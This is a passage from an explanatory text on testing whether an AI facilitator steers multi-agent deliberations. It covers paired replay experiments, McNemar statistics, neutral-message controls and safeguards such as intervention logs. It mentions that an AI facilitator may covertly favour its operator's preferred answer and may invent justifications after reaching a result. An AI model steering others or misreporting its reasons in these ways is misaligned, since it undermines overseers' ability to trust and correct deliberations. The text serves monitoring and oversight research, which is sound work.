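2. **Run each exchange until the trigger.** This might be an objection that has gone unanswered for a full round. The program saves the transcript at that point.
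3. **Continue two copies.** One receives the facilitator's message and the other doesn't. Everything else stays the same, including the models, their settings, the number of remaining rounds and the closing rule.
4. **Score both final answers.** A script can do this for yes-or-no answers. If a judge has to read them, it should not know which copy received the message.

Suppose the company does this with 200 exchanges.

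| | Wrong with the message | Right with the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wrong without it** | 48 | 24 (repaired) |
| **Right without it** | 10 (spoiled) | 118 |

The number of right answers rises from 128 (64%) without the message to 142 (71%) with it, a net gain of 7 percentage points. Reporting only the 24 corrected answers would make the message look much better than it is.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the gain could easily be luck. It ignores the 166 pairs in which both copies were right or both were wrong, because they don't favour either side. If the message made no difference, each of the other 34 pairs would be equally likely to be a repair or a spoiled answer, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

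(24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 196 / 34 ≈ 5.8

The *p*-value is about 0.02, so a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50 if the message had no effect. The size of the gain is much less certain, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 13 points.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If the company had used the message in 200 exchanges and omitted it from 200 different ones, the same 64% and 71% would have given a *p*-value of about 0.14. If the message does add 7 points and changes the result in 17% of pairs, a test with 200 pairs will still miss the effect about a third of the time. With around 270 pairs, it would miss the effect a fifth of the time.

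The same table gives the recovery and disruption rates that Vasudev and colleagues used to decide when to step in. The message rescued 24 of 72 failing exchanges (33%) and ruined 10 of 128 successful ones (8%). It therefore rescues more exchanges than it ruins when the failure rate is above 8 / (33 + 8), or about 19%. Exchanges that reach this trigger fail 36% of the time, so the message is worth sending. This result doesn't cover exchanges that never reach the trigger, where the agents may need less help.

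### A neutral message and repeated runs

The test so far compares a message with silence, but any message might make the agents read the contract again. The classroom experiment had a similar weakness, because the neutral moderators' script was shorter and gave them nothing to say halfway through. Comparing the two kinds of biased moderator avoids this problem, because both spoke about as much.

A third copy of each exchange can therefore receive a neutral message of about the same length. In the contract debate, a neutral alternative to the message about the unanswered objection could read:

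> "The second round has now ended and the third is about to begin. Please each look again at the contract and at the messages sent so far. Then answer the original question again with yes, no or cannot tell."

Suppose 135 of the 200 answers are right with the neutral message. Half of the 7-point gain then seems to come from asking the agents to look again. Suppose also that 20 answers are right only with the facilitator's message, and 13 only with the neutral one. McNemar's statistic is 49 / 33, or about 1.5, and the *p*-value is about 0.22. The company would have evidence that asking the agents to look again helps, but not that mentioning the objection adds anything. The neutral message gives the agents less of a hint, so it would be the safer choice until a larger test showed otherwise.

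The other control measures how much answers vary by chance. Agents often change their answers even without new information, so the operator should continue two copies of each exchange with no message. Suppose 12 of the 200 exchanges are right only in the first copy and 11 only in the second. Then 23 pairs differ without any intervention, so many of the 24 "repairs" may have been luck. No single repaired exchange proves that the message worked; the evidence is the imbalance between 24 and 10.

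Running each copy several times gives a more reliable estimate of the message's effect than running each once. For example, the agents might reach the right answer in two of five runs without the message and four of five with it. Repeated runs of the same contract dispute are not independent cases, however, so the statistical analysis should treat the dispute as the unit. Otherwise, 200 disputes run ten times each would be counted as 2,000 cases.

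An operator who tries 20 messages that have no effect should expect about one of them to look significant at the usual 5% level, so it is sensible to choose the best wording on one set of questions and test it on another.

### Steering on questions without a correct answer

Replaying the deliberation can show whether the agents' answer depends on the facilitator, but not whether they are right that the company should spare a supplier from bankruptcy.

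An operator can test for steering by continuing each saved exchange once with facilitator X and once with facilitator Y, which could be two models or a model and a person. Suppose that in 100 exchanges, the agents recommend cancelling 62 times under X and 48 times under Y. If 20 exchanges end in "cancel" only under X and 6 only under Y, McNemar's statistic is 196 / 26, or about 7.5 (*p* about 0.006), so at least one facilitator is influencing the recommendation.

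Swapping one facilitator for another can't show which one steered the result, and it misses any leaning they share. In the charity study, the facilitators lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 3.8 and 5.5 points. Comparing them only with each other would have shown just a 1.7-point difference, so the test also needs a copy of the deliberation with no facilitator.

Facilitators have been studied this way in deliberation among people. Spada and Vreeland describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that randomly assigned moderators to groups, some of them to more than one. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers.

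Another check is to reverse the order in which the facilitator presents the options. If the agents choose "cancel" in 58 of 100 exchanges when the facilitator lists it first, and in 44 of 100 when it comes second, listing it first raises its share by about 14 percentage points. Using each order half the time balances out this effect, but it does not remove a preference for cancelling that persists in either order. Detecting that preference requires the comparison with no facilitator.

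The operator should also check that these tests can detect steering. As in the classroom experiment, the operator can secretly instruct a facilitator to favour cancelling in one set of copies and to oppose it in another. If the test finds no difference, it may be too small, or the agents may be hard to steer. Giving the agents a false vote count, like the false average in the Delphi experiment, would show how readily they follow a reported majority. Deceiving people this way raises ethical problems, but an operator can delete the copies afterwards.

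### Safeguards

Replay tests show how a facilitator behaves on average. Safeguards should make steering harder in the exchanges whose results will be used, or at least leave a trace of it. The studies above measured steering, but none compared groups with and without these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log every intervention | Lets someone else replay it and look for one-sided habits | Untested as a protection |
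| State the reason beforehand | Stops the facilitator from inventing a justification after seeing the result | Untested |
| Hide the preferred answer from the facilitator | Removes one motive and one source of hints | Untested; facilitators with no assigned favourite still moved money in the charity study |
| Assign facilitators at random | Stops interested parties from choosing a sympathetic one | Used in São Tomé and Príncipe, but not compared with other methods |
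| Pair facilitators with opposing views | Lets their biases offset each other | Recommended by Spada and Vreeland; untested in deliberation |
| Warn participants about steering | Makes them more resistant | Supported by persuasion research on people; untested in these settings |

A useful log contains the trigger, the exact message, the facilitator's identity and the saved transcript. The program should write the log so the facilitator can't leave anything out. Patterns across entries will be more informative than single entries. Suppose the facilitator reopened the minority's objection in 18 of 20 debates where the minority opposed cancelling, but in only 9 of 20 where the minority favoured it. Each message might look fair on its own, but together they would favour the side against cancelling.

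People's stated reasons are probably more useful than models'. Batra and colleagues found that agents often write their reasons after settling on an answer, and an AI facilitator may do the same. A reason that refers to a fixed rule, such as "objection 3 has had no reply for a full round", is easier to check than a general claim that the discussion needed balance.

The company can easily hide the manager's preferred answer from the facilitator. The facilitator can notice that an objection has no reply without knowing that the manager hopes to cancel the order or how the agents have voted. Hiding this information protects against deliberate favouritism and against a model's tendency to favour the answer its operator wants. It doesn't correct habits such as restating unusual proposals, so the company would still need the replay with no facilitator.

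Warning agents that "the facilitator may be biased" might lead them to ignore useful corrections as well as misleading hints. The company can test the warning like any other message, by counting how often it stops agents from fixing a wrong answer and how often it stops them from abandoning a right one.
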